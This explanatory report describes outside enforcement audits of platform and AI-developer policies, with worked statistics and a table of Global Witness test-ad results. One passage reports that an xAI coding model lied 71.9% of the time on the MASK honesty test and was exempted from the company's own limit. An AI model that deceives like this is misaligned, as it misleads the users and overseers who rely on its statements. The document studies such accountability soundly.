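# How outsiders check whether technology companies enforce their own policies, and which methods work for AI developers

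## What an outside audit of enforcement is

Technology companies publish rules about what people may advertise, post or do with their products. They mostly judge for themselves how well they enforce them, but outsiders sometimes check. In early 2023, for example, the campaign group Global Witness submitted ten ads containing violent hatred of LGBTQ+ people to Facebook, TikTok and YouTube in Ireland. TikTok and YouTube approved all ten and Facebook rejected two, according to The Irish Times' *Hateful ads submitted to Facebook, TikTok and YouTube approved by platforms* (2023). None of the ads ran.

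An enforcement audit is a planned test of whether a company does what it says it does in a published policy. An outside auditor is a person or group who runs the test without the company's permission, pay or internal data. Narayanan and Lee (2022) use "audit" in much the same way in *Security policy audits*, for research done without the company's cooperation. They want such research because a firm hired by the company works for the company, while an outside auditor works on behalf of the people who use the service. Their own audits often looked for flaws nobody had listed. An enforcement audit is narrower because the company has already written down the standard.

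Some auditors do get inside access, but that does not guarantee that they test enforcement. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to undergo independent audits, and it bans ads based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined how auditors handled that ban. Meta's auditors based reasonable certainty on the age the user had stated, so their audit missed any 13-year-old who claimed to be an adult. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated how it sorts minors from adults, but gave neither a method nor an accuracy figure. For AI companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security practices, which also requires inside access.

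### Good rules, enforced rules and less harm

An enforcement audit shows only whether a company enforces a rule, not whether the rule is good or whether enforcing it reduces harm. People who read about a failed test often draw broader conclusions.

Bad rules and bad enforcement are easy to mix up because they can produce the same result. In a SIM swap, a fraudster rings a phone company, poses as a customer and has the customer's number moved to a new SIM card. Narayanan and Lee report that their group tried this on its own numbers, ten times at each of five American carriers, and succeeded in 39 of 50 attempts. One carrier accepted details of recent incoming calls as proof of identity, but an attacker can create those calls by ringing the victim first. Staff who followed that rule were following a bad rule. Other staff forgot to check who was calling, and in those cases the rule may have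 been fine. The 39 successes include both kinds of failure, even though a bad rule has to be rewritten while staff who forget a rule need better training.

Harm is even harder to establish. In a similar test in South Africa, Global Witness (2023) withdrew its ads before anyone saw them, so the test could not show that failure to enforce such policies "has real-world impacts and costs lives", as the group said, though that may well be true. Harm can also occur when a policy is fully enforced. In 2018 Facebook began requiring people who bought election ads in the United States to confirm their identity and nationality. Even perfect enforcement of that rule would not have stopped a verified American from buying ads full of falsehoods.

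### The chain of enforcement

Between a written rule and a banned account lie several steps, and a company can fail at any of them.

| Link | What the company does | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Publishes what it forbids | The public text, but not the internal guidance that reviewers use |
| Detection | Flags possible violations, through software or users' reports | Nothing directly |
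| Review | Decides whether a flagged item breaks the rule | The outcome for items the auditor submitted or reported; seldom the reasons |
| Action | Rejects, removes, restricts or bans | Much of it for public content; almost none for other people's private accounts |
| Appeal | Reconsiders a decision | The auditor's own appeals |
| Published figures | Counts what it detected, removed or banned | The totals, but not the records behind them |

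Outsiders cannot see the middle of the enforcement process. All three platforms in the Irish test accepted an ad calling on people to burn gay people, and nobody outside could tell whether software had failed to flag it or a reviewer had looked at it and let it pass. The difference has little effect on the audit's verdict, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to fix the problem.

A test can also miss enforcement that happens after it stops. Meta responded to the Irish test by saying that it checks ads both before and after they go live. Global Witness had observed only the earlier checks, so Meta's point is partly fair, though Meta conceded in the same statement that such ads should not be approved.

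Observing the later stages of enforcement requires a different study design. Vekaria, Shafiq and Zannettou (2023), in *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy*, analysed about 35,000 ads that had already appeared on the platform. Nearly 38% broke Twitter's rules on adult content, and Twitter eventually removed about 63% of those. Only the removal rate describes Twitter's enforcement, since the violation rate describes what advertisers did. Roughly 14 of every 100 ads in the study broke the rules and stayed up.

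### Two kinds of mistake

Enforcement produces a false negative when it misses a violation and a false positive when it treats permitted content or conduct as a violation. Any large platform makes both errors, and a test designed to find one will usually miss the other. Submitting ten hateful ads, for example, can reveal only false negatives, so a platform that rejected every ad would pass the test.

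Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021), in *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, ran the opposite test, checking whether Facebook and Google blocked ads that their rules allowed. During the 2018 US midterm elections, when both companies restricted political advertising to verified buyers, volunteers posted 477 permitted ads, including ads for government websites and for civic events unconnected with the election. Google blocked none. Facebook wrongly blocked 4.2% overall, but 17.5% of the ads for government websites.

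When ads are public, outsiders can count both the ads a company wrongly flags and the ones it misses. Facebook asks advertisers to declare ads about politics, elections or social issues, and tries to catch the ones they don't declare. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) studied about 33.8 million ads that ran between July 2020 and February 2021 on pages that carry political advertising. Some 189,000 were undeclared ads that either Facebook or the researchers had judged political. From a hand check of 600 ads, the researchers estimated that 55% of the ads Facebook caught, about 40,000, were not political. Facebook also missed nearly 117,000 undeclared ads from political actors.

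So Facebook was wrong about roughly 83% of the 189,000 ads. The same mistakes are less than 0.5% of all 33.8 million ads. Both figures are correct, but the first is the better measure of enforcement because it leaves out the millions of ads that required no difficult decision. The count of missed political ads is probably too low, because the researchers looked only among known political actors, and other people also buy political ads.

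### From housing tests to platform audits

The audit method predates technology platforms. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development used paired testing to measure racial discrimination in housing, which a single rejected applicant can rarely prove. Two testers, as alike as possible except in race, ask about the same home, and the auditor compares how the landlord treats them. Researchers later adapted the method to hiring by mailing employers equivalent CVs under names such as Emily and Lakisha. This avoided a problem with live testers, who always differ in more than one respect. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) trace this history in *Auditing Algorithms* and add that the results often ended up in court, and that researchers therefore kept their designs "so simple that even a lawyer or judge can understand them".

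Sandvig and colleagues proposed five ways to apply the idea to online platforms. In a code audit, researchers obtain the platform's algorithm and examine it. In a noninvasive user audit, they ask ordinary users what they did and saw, or collect records of it with the users' consent. In a scraping audit, they write a script that repeatedly queries the platform and saves the results. In a sock puppet audit, they write programs that pose as users. In a crowdsourced or collaborative audit, paid or volunteer humans replace those programs. Sandvig and colleagues thought this last design was the most promising, partly because they expected using a script to carry more legal risk under American computer-misuse law than having a person do the same thing.

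The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was, without drawing conclusions about any particular landlord. A platform audit produces a finding about one named company, so Sandvig and colleagues expected "organized and powerful corporate opposition".

An enforcement auditor also has less need for the second tester, because the auditor can compare the company's conduct with its own rule. In a housing test, the standard of comparison is how the white applicant is treated. Pairs are still useful for checking whether a company applies its rule evenly. In the South African test, Facebook rejected one ad in English and Afrikaans but approved it in Xhosa and Zulu.

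### What AI developers promise

A usage policy is an AI developer's set of rules on what customers may do with its models. Much as Facebook does with advertisers, the developer makes rules for other people and has to catch those who break them. The whole chain of enforcement therefore applies, but outsiders can see far less of it because most conversations with a model are private. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that the prohibitions were clear but that it was hard to tell how developers enforced them. Of 14 developers, 10 had disclosed some high-level detail about enforcement, 8 whether users could appeal, and 7 whether users received a justification. Google had disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its policy for generative AI. Publishing such a policy costs a company almost nothing if it doesn't enforce it, so there is good reason to test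 whether it does.

A voluntary safety commitment is a developer's public promise about testing, security or disclosure that no law originally required. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed at the White House to eight commitments, among them to test their models for listed risks and to report publicly what the models can and cannot do. More companies joined later, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) covers sixteen.

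The next large set of commitments came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen organisations signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. In the extreme case, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

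Only the company that makes a commitment of this kind can break it. An auditor therefore cannot test enforcement by breaking the rule, as Global Witness did, and has to look for evidence such as a missing report or a missed deadline. The Seoul text lets companies withhold some of that evidence. Its signatories promised to be transparent about how they carry out their commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and they decide for themselves when these exceptions apply.

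### Why a broken promise can have legal weight

A "voluntary" commitment is one that no law required the company to make. Breaking it may still be illegal, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and the states have nearly identical powers. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a legal commentary published four days after the White House announcement, explained how these powers apply to AI pledges. A promise counts whether the company makes it in its terms of service, in a blog post or at a public event. The FTC has brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programmes. It also considers the overall impression a reasonable consumer would take away, so a hedge such as "prioritizing" protects a company less than it would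 in a contract. However, most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have ruled on fewer of these arguments than the number of cases suggests. A pledge to governments about, say, guarding a model against theft is also probably harder to present as a deception of consumers.

Outside findings can contribute to such cases. Academic researchers discovered that Facebook was using the phone numbers people gave it for account security to target them with ads. Narayanan and Lee connect that discovery to Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the FTC, which also covered other privacy charges.

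In the largest recent case, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta in October 2026 to pay the state $25 billion after a jury found that it had deceived Facebook users about privacy and content moderation (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion*, 2026). The judge pointed to 26 deceptive statements made over more than 11 years (Hendricks, *'No corporation is too powerful'*, 2026). Facebook had promised, for example, to tell users when apps misused their data, but notified the users of only two apps out of thousands. Meta's lawyers objected that the state never showed that any New Mexican had seen, relied on or been harmed by the statements, and the company says it will appeal. The judge also found that Facebook kept making the promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them. An outside auditor can show that a company's practice differs from its promises, but could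 not have seen those warnings.

States have begun to use the same kind of law against an AI developer. In October, Phillips reported in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (2026) that eight states had sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. California's attorney general sued the company in November over what the state calls deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

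## Turning a published policy into a claim that can be tested

Companies rarely write their rules and promises as statements that a test could prove false. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the invented example of a firm whose AI agent sends emails. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", but does not specify the month, the version of its approval policy or whether one approval can cover a batch. Zhao rewrites this as a claim an auditor could check: in March, the agent complied with version 3 of the policy whenever it emailed an attachment to somebody outside the firm. The new claim covers less, since it excludes emails without attachments and allows batch approval.

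Outside auditors have to do the same rewriting with rules that companies wrote for advertisers, users and lawyers. They save a dated copy of the text, split it into single claims, sort the claims by type, define what counts as a pass, and then choose a method and a sample. The order matters because an auditor who sets the pass mark after seeing the results can make almost any company fail.

### Saving the text

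On 9 October 2025, YouTube removed colloidal silver, a liquid that some people swallow as a remedy, from its list of harmful substances. It gave no notice beyond the policy page itself, according to Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026). A video recommending the liquid would have been a reasonable test item before the change but a doubtful one afterward.

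Open Terms Archive is a French initiative that keeps dated copies of such texts. Contributors tell its software where a policy is and which part of the page to read. The software downloads the page several times a day, compares it with the last copy and publishes every new version. One of the initiative's collections has covered 12 generative AI services since November 2025. The European Commission built its own database on the same software, with 790 documents at launch, according to its *Digital Services Terms and Conditions Database User Guide*.

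Small edits can change what an auditor has to do. Open Terms Archive's *Memos* (2026) records that Pinterest replaced physical pharmacies with physical casinos in its list of ads barred from Qatar and Saudi Arabia. Telegram set a minimum age of 18 for "citizens" of EU countries and the United Kingdom, then changed "citizens" to "users", so a test account now needs the right location rather than the right nationality. Some edits apply in only one country. TikTok has had separate American terms since January 2026, so an auditor needs the text for the country where the test will run.

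A test also has to use a product that the rule covers. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) describes how OpenAI reorganised its usage policy into three lists in January 2024. One applied to everybody, one to people building on its models, and one to the GPT Store, where users share customised versions of ChatGPT. The ban on versions aimed at "fostering romantic companionship" was on the store's list, so a companion chatbot elsewhere would have been a poor test of it.

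A version number doesn't reliably show whether a policy has changed. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers and found nine files that developers had replaced with altered text but no new version number. Most of the changes were trivial, but two that Meta made to its framework were not. One changed the trigger for withholding a model from release. The other deleted the words "match or" from the statement of what the framework covered, so it no longer covered a model that equalled the most capable existing models without exceeding them. Zhu saved a hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a character.

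Developers' own summaries of their revisions can't replace saved copies. Zhu found that these summaries failed to identify 64% of the changes that affected what a commitment required. The figure falls to 30% if mentioning the general area of a change counts as identifying it.

A company can change its practice without changing its published policy. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly tested models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on more than 400 social issues and recorded which requests the models refused. This let them detect unannounced policy changes. A company may also simplify its public text while tightening its internal procedures, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns.

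### One claim at a time

Before the 2022 US midterm elections, Global Witness and researchers at New York University submitted 20 ads containing election disinformation to each of Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. TikTok approved 90% of the ads it received. Global Witness' *Facebook and TikTok fail to block deceptive ads* quotes TikTok's response that it does "prohibit and remove election misinformation and paid political advertising".

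That statement contains four claims. TikTok can prohibit content just by publishing a rule, but it can only remove an ad or post that has already appeared, so an auditor who withdraws ads before they run cannot test removal. Misinformation and political advertising also need separate tests, because a false ad about voting may break both rules, and if TikTok rejects it, outsiders cannot tell which rule it applied. A truthful campaign ad would test only the ban on political advertising.

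In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026), a computer security paper about software that decides who may open which files, a reader writes out each flat prohibition in a policy's prose description as a separate clause. The reader notes the sentence each clause came from and freezes the list before any testing. An auditor of a platform can do the same, and freezing the list makes it harder to drop claims that the company turned out to honor.

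A claim's wording determines how much it commits the company to. Zhu ranks "must", "will" and plain statements of practice as the strongest commitments, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", and then "may" and "could". A company that says it "aims to" review every ad has not clearly broken its word if it misses one. Zhu also treats every item in a list introduced by "including" as part of the rule, but treats items introduced by "for example" as illustrations.

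Some wording will remain open to argument, and OpenAI has defended itself by calling its own framework "ambiguous". Auditors can write down how they interpret the policy before the test and, where two readings are reasonable, score the company under both. Auditors who submit test ads can avoid the problem more simply by using only ads that break the rule on any sensible reading.

### Four kinds of claim

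Once the claims are separate, the auditor can sort them by what would prove them false.

| Kind | Example | What an outsider can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "Such ads are not allowed" | Forbidden ads that pass review or run |
| Feature | "Adults cannot message teenagers" | A message that gets through between two test accounts |
| Process | "We test before release" | Traces, such as a dated test report |
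| Disclosure | "We will publish" | The document, its date and its contents |

Testing an outcome claim usually means measuring how often enforcement fails. One forbidden ad that gets through contradicts the policy's literal wording, but no large platform catches everything, so readers will want to know the failure rate. Outsiders usually check these claims by submitting test ads or searching a public ad library.

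A feature claim is about what the product makes possible, so a single message from an adult's test account to a teenager's may be enough to disprove it. The auditor has to record the ages on the accounts, whether the two already follow each other, the country and the app version. A message that fails to arrive proves less, because the platform may restrict all new accounts. Sending the same message to another adult would help rule that out.

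Process claims are the hardest for outsiders to test, because they see the product and perhaps a report but not the work. Google promises in its safety framework to run evaluations when a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on monitoring by the Midas Project. When the project asked about an update in February 2026, Google said it had conducted additional safety evaluations. Outsiders could dispute whether the update was "meaningful", but they had no way to check whether the evaluations took place.

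Disclosure claims are the easiest to test, particularly when they come with a deadline. Gallagher reports that xAI published a reasonably complete safety framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline it had set itself. A saved copy is still useful, because companies can edit a report after publishing it. Open Terms Archive's *DSA Systemic Risks Reports Archive* tracks such changes to the risk assessments that the DSA requires from large platforms.

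A single sentence in a policy can contain more than one kind of claim. "We test every model before release and publish the results" contains a process claim and a disclosure claim. A company that tested a model only after release but published the results promptly would break the process claim and keep the disclosure claim.

### Fixing the pass mark

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. One proven exception contradicts the claim. To support it, an auditor needs evidence that the records cover every relevant action and that each action complied. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Outsiders almost never have complete records, so they can hardly ever support such a claim, though they can often contradict it.

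To test a claim about rates, the auditor has to choose a threshold. Suppose an auditor decides that a platform fails if it approves more than 10% of forbidden ads, and plans to submit 20. By the arithmetic explained below, six approvals would be enough to show failure with 95% confidence. Five or fewer would be inconclusive, even if there were none, because a platform with an approval rate somewhat above 10% could still reject all 20 ads by luck. Showing that the rate was below 10% would take 36 rejections in a row. It is better to do this calculation before paying for the ads, while the auditor can still change the sample size.

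The pass mark also needs a scope that specifies which models it covers. Gallagher describes how xAI's framework barred the deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit did not apply to coding models.

### Small samples and what they cover

In the Irish test, TikTok approved all ten hateful ads, but it might not approve every such ad. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for its true approval rate runs from about 69% to 100%. If the true rate were 69%, the chance of ten approvals in a row would be 0.69¹⁰, or about 2.5%. Lower rates would make that result even less likely, so the interval excludes them. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) defines the interval as the set of rates that a statistical test at the 5% level would not reject, with half of that 5% at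 each end.

YouTube rejected all 20 of the midterm ads. When a platform approves none of n ads, the exact interval for its approval rate runs from 0 to 1 − 0.025^(1/n), a formula that *Scoring What Matters* (2026) uses for comparing language models. For 20 ads, the upper limit is 16.8%. The standard textbook formula would give an interval of 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that 20 rejections are enough to show YouTube never approves such ads. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the textbook interval is unreliable for small samples with very high or low rates. The exact interval is often wider than it needs to be.

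Small samples also make comparisons unreliable. Facebook approved 20% of the English midterm ads and 50% of the Spanish ones, according to The Media Leader's *TikTok and Facebook ‘fail to detect election misinformation ads’*. The gap may reflect neglect of Spanish speakers, but with only ten ads in each language, it could also be chance. The counts were two and five, with exact intervals of roughly 3% to 56% and 19% to 81%. If language made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about a third of the time.

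These calculations assume that each ad is an independent trial, which is doubtful here. TikTok approved 90% of the 20 ads, so it rejected two, but Global Witness refers to "the one ad" that it rejected. The 20 ads were therefore probably ten texts in two languages. If YouTube always made the same decision on both versions of a text, its result would be 0 approvals out of 10, with an upper limit of 31%. YouTube also suspended the channel that had posted the ads. If it had already begun to distrust the account, it may have rejected some of the later ads for that reason rather than for their content.

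A more basic limit is that the auditors wrote the ads. A confidence interval applies only to the population that was randomly sampled, and these ads were not a random sample of what advertisers send to YouTube. At best, the interval describes other ads the same people might have written in the same style and submitted in the same way. Real advertisers may disguise their violations better, use older accounts or write in other languages. In a similar experiment in Brazil, YouTube approved every disinformation ad, so a range of 0% to 17% did not describe its enforcement everywhere.

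Companies often complain that such samples are small. Testing a thousand hand-made ads would narrow the confidence interval, but the result would still be an approval rate for hand-made ads only. However, if a platform approves crude, obvious violations, that is good evidence that it doesn't reliably catch subtle ones.

### Precision, recall and the missing denominator

Two measures describe how well a company separates violations from permitted content. Suppose a platform reviews 10,000 ads, of which 200 break a rule:

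| | Breaks the rule | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Allowed | 80 | 9,770 | 9,850 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of blocked ads that broke the rule, here 120 of 150, or 80%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking ads that the platform blocked, here 120 of 200, or 60%. The 30 false positives lower precision, and the 80 false negatives lower recall.

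Someone who searches the platform for violations sees only the ads it allowed. Even if they find all 80 forbidden ads, they cannot work out recall, because they don't know how many the platform blocked. The platform missed 40% of forbidden ads if advertisers submitted 200, but only one in a thousand if they submitted 80,000. The 80 ads still show that enforcement sometimes fails, which may be enough to refute a promise that it never does.

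Sometimes outsiders can see both groups. Le Pochat and colleagues had data on the undeclared political ads that Facebook caught and on many that it missed. Their figures imply a precision of about 45% and a recall of about 22%. They probably undercounted the missed ads, which would make the true recall lower.

Auditors who submit their own ads know the denominator, since they know how many forbidden ads they sent. They still cannot measure the platform's ordinary precision, because precision depends on the mix of forbidden and permitted ads. If an auditor sent 100 of each to the platform in the table, it would block about 60 of the forbidden ads and probably none of the permitted ones. Its precision would then be close to 100%, even though its review had not improved. The auditor should instead report the share of forbidden ads the platform approved and the share of permitted ads it blocked.

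Measuring the second rate requires control items, which are permitted ads that resemble the forbidden ones as closely as possible. For an ad giving a false voting date, the control might be the same ad with the right date, if the platform accepts election information at all. Without controls, YouTube's perfect score in the midterm test could mean either that it recognised the falsehoods or that it rejected anything about elections from an unfamiliar account.

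### Agreement between raters

People may disagree about whether an item breaks the rule, so the usual check is to have two raters label the same items without seeing each other's answers. They should label test ads before submission, so that the platform's decision cannot influence their labels.

The percentage of items on which two raters agree can mislead. At one stage Zhu had a language model label 249 disputed passages again without seeing the earlier labels. The new and old labels agreed 93% of the time on whether a change was material. But nearly all the changes were material, and two raters who applied that label to 93% of the passages at random would agree about 87% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better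 than chance. Zhu's alpha was 0.43, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

Low agreement between raters often suggests a flaw in the question. Zhu's raters disagreed mostly about whether a developer had fully or only partly announced a change. The study's lenient figure doesn't depend on that distinction, because it counts a partly announced change as identified. Raters can also agree because they share the same misreading. Zhu's second raters were all language models, so no other human coded the documents independently. In an audit that uses test ads, the easiest way to use a second rater is to discard, before submission to the platform, any ad on which the two raters disagree.

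## Submitting test ads that break the rules

In March 2022, Global Witness tested whether Facebook could recognise calls to violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. Facebook had admitted in 2018 that it had done too little to stop people using the platform to incite violence there. By the end of 2018, it had 99 reviewers who spoke the country's languages, up from two in early 2015, according to The Diplomat's *Facebook Fails to Detect Hate Speech Against Rohingya, Report Claims* (2022).

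The auditors took eight real examples of hate speech from a report by a UN fact-finding mission. They turned each one into an image ad in Burmese, submitted it with a future publication date and recorded Facebook's decision. They then deleted each ad before anyone could see it and asked the company for comment. Facebook approved all eight ads and did not reply. The rights group Progressive Voice republished the full account as *Facebook approves adverts containing hate speech inciting violence and genocide* (2022). Global Witness and its partners followed the same steps, with small changes, in later tests.

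Global Witness used ads because a platform can review them before they go public. Ordinary posts go public at once, so testing with them would mean publishing hate speech. Facebook's owner, Meta, also claims to hold ads to an "even stricter" standard than posts. In *Now is the time to kill*, a report on a later test in Ethiopia, Global Witness therefore argues that if Facebook misses hate speech in ads, it is even less likely to catch it in posts. The group never claimed that ads were the main way hatred spread in Myanmar.

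### Reading the platform's decision

A rejection doesn't always mean that the platform recognised the violation, so an auditor who records only the rejection can overstate how well the platform enforces its policy. In Kenya in June 2022, Global Witness and Foxglove, a legal non-profit, submitted ten hate speech ads in Swahili and ten in English. VOA Zimbabwe reported that Facebook approved all the Swahili ads but at first rejected three of the English ones under its grammar and profanity policy. The auditors corrected the grammar and removed the swear words but left in the calls to kill people, and Facebook approved the ads.

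The campaign group Ekō had a similar result before Germany's election in February 2025. It submitted ten ads that expressed hatred of Muslims, immigrants and Jews and used AI-generated pictures. *X, Meta Approved Antisemitic and Anti-Muslim Ads Targeting German Voters Before Election* (Swindle, 2025) reports that Meta approved five and rejected the other five because they might be political or social-issue ads. Meta stopped half of the ads but cited hate speech for none of them, so an auditor should report both how many ads were rejected and how many were rejected for hate speech.

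Ads that appear approved may also never have been reviewed. In December 2023, Global Witness and the Legal Resources Centre, a South African public interest law group, sent four platforms 40 ads containing hate speech against women journalists. X listed them as "scheduled", which is neither an approval nor a rejection. To find out what the label meant, Global Witness published three harmless ads full of spelling mistakes and poor images. X then halted two of the 40 hateful ads, apparently because publishing the new ones had triggered a review. Global Witness counted the other 38 as approved, but X may never have reviewed them. The same may be true of the ten ads in Ekō's German test, all of which X scheduled instantly.

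Auditors also have to decide how long to wait, because a platform can take days to reject an ad. In the test before the 2022 US midterms, YouTube rejected half of the ads within a day and the rest over the next few days, according to *TikTok and Facebook fail to detect election disinformation in the U.S*, by Cybersecurity for Democracy, the New York University team that ran the test with Global Witness. For an Irish test in 2024, Global Witness waited at least 48 hours, according to Digital Watch's *TikTok fails disinformation test ahead of EU elections, study reveals*.

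### What repeated tests add

Global Witness and its partners ran all of the tests below except the last, which is Ekō's.

| Test | Ads sent to each platform | Ads approved |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, March 2022 | 8 | Facebook 8 |
| Ethiopia, 2022 | 12 | Facebook 12 |
| Kenya, June 2022 | 20 | Facebook 20, three of them after edits |
| Norway, 2022 | 12 | Facebook 12 |
| Brazil, August 2022 | 10 | Facebook 10 |
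| United States, October 2022 | 20 | TikTok 18; Facebook 5, then 7 in a repeat; YouTube 0 |
| Ireland, early 2023 | 10 | TikTok 10; YouTube 10; Facebook 8 |
| South Africa, December 2023 | 40 | Facebook 40; TikTok 40; YouTube 40, with limits on 21; X unclear |
| India, early 2024 | 48 | YouTube 48 |
| Ireland, before the June 2024 EU elections | 16 | TikTok 16; YouTube 2; X 0 |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 4 | TikTok 0; YouTube 0 |
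| United States, October 2024 | 8 | TikTok 4; YouTube 4, but it let none run; Facebook 1 |
| Ireland, November 2024 | 28 | TikTok 11 |
| Germany, February 2025 | 10 | Meta 5; X unclear |

A single failed test does not show whether the platform could have done better, but comparing tests across countries can help show this. In 2022, YouTube rejected every test ad about the United States midterms while approving every ad in a test in Brazil at the same time, although the falsehoods were very similar. YouTube evidently had some way of catching such ads but did not use it, or did not use it well, in Brazil. Results differed again in 2024, when YouTube approved every test ad in India but rejected 14 of 16 in Ireland and approved none in Britain. Global Witness (2024) concluded that platforms enforced their rules more in Europe and the United States than in Africa, Asia and South America.

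Neglect of less common languages can't be the whole explanation, because platforms also approved ads in English. YouTube approved the English ads in India along with the Hindi and Telugu ones, and Facebook approved English hate speech ads in Kenya and Norway. The Norwegian case also doesn't fit the idea that platforms simply look after rich countries.

Comparisons between countries are weaker when the tests concern different rules. Comparing Facebook's results on Kenyan hate speech with its results on American disinformation, for example, mixes the effect of the country with the effect of the rule. Facebook approved no more than seven of the 20 American disinformation ads, which looks far better than its record in Kenya. But Global Witness reported that in a parallel American test of death threats against election workers, Facebook approved 90% of the English ads and 60% of the Spanish ones.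 TikTok approved nearly all the disinformation ads but suspended the account that submitted the threats. YouTube's results in Brazil and the United States are a fairer comparison, though the ads in those two tests were not identical.

Sending the same ads to the same platform twice shows how consistent its review is. The midterm auditors first submitted their ads to Facebook from Britain, and it approved three of the ten English ads and two of the Spanish ones. Two days later they resubmitted the ads from a different account in the United States, and Facebook approved more of the Spanish ads than the English ones. This reversal is another reason not to blame the gap between the languages on neglect of Spanish speakers. In Brazil, Facebook approved some ads in October that it had rejected in an earlier round.

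Repeating a test can also show whether a company improves after hearing about a failure. In Brazil, Facebook's approval rate fell from 100% to between 20% and 50% after Global Witness told it about the first test. In Ethiopia, nothing seems to have changed after a Meta spokesperson conceded that the ads should not have passed. A week later, Facebook approved two more within hours. Global Witness also resubmitted two of its Kenyan ads after Meta published a long description of its election preparations, and Facebook approved them again, according to WHYY's *In a 3rd test, Facebook still fails to block hate speech*.

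Some improvement may come from the company learning from the test itself. Foxglove's *We helped reduce hate speech on Facebook in the Kenyan election* (2022) quotes a letter in which Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, wrote that pressure over the Kenyan findings had helped the company improve its AI systems so that they could find "the same or similar content in the future". If the systems mainly learned to catch the same content, Facebook would score better on a repeat test without getting much better at catching other ads that break the rules. An auditor can guard against this by mixing the old ads with new ones that break the same rule.

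The American test of October 2024 was harder than the one in 2022 because the auditors replaced some letters with numbers and symbols, a common trick for evading text filters. Facebook approved only one of eight ads, and Newsday (2024) reported that Global Witness saw improvement since 2022, especially at Facebook. Facebook may have improved, but with only eight ads tested, its true approval rate could be anywhere up to about 53%, a range that includes both of its 2022 results.

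TikTok's results in Ireland show a clearer change. After approving all 16 ads before the EU elections, TikTok introduced new practices for moderating political ads, and in November it approved 11 of 28. Silicon Republic's *TikTok fails to stop political disinformation in Ireland* (2024) reports that three of those 11 were in English and eight in Irish. With 14 ads in each language, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight, so another test is needed to establish whether TikTok's moderation is weaker in Irish.

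### Ads compared with ordinary posts

Global Witness argues that a platform which misses hate speech in ads will also miss it in posts. This argument depends on Meta's claim that it judges ads more strictly, which the Ethiopian test had already given some reason to doubt. All 12 ads in that test used text from Facebook posts that people had reported. Facebook had removed seven of those posts, but then approved all 12 texts as ads. The comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody can report an ad before it runs.

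AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, made a more direct comparison using pornography, which Meta bans. Its report *Pay-to-Play* (2025) identified more than 3,000 pornographic ads that Meta had approved and distributed over the previous year, with over eight million views in the EU. When the same material appeared as posts from ordinary accounts, Meta's systems detected and removed it. Meta therefore had the technology to detect these images but did not apply it effectively to the ads.

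AI Forensics started with ads that had already passed Meta's review, so its sample could not include images that Meta caught as ads but would have missed as posts. The study therefore doesn't show which kind of review catches more pornography overall. It does prove that the two differ and that ad review is sometimes laxer, so researchers who want to know how well Meta reviews posts have to test posts rather than infer the answer from ads.

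### How the companies replied

After the Irish test in 2023, Meta objected that the ads "never went live", which was true only because the auditors had withdrawn them. In October 2024, TikTok similarly said that its first stage of moderation had wrongly approved four ads but that they "did not run on our platform". YouTube responded to the Indian test by saying that the auditors had withdrawn the ads before its checks, according to ThePrint's *YouTube okayed ads with polls disinfo, report finds*.

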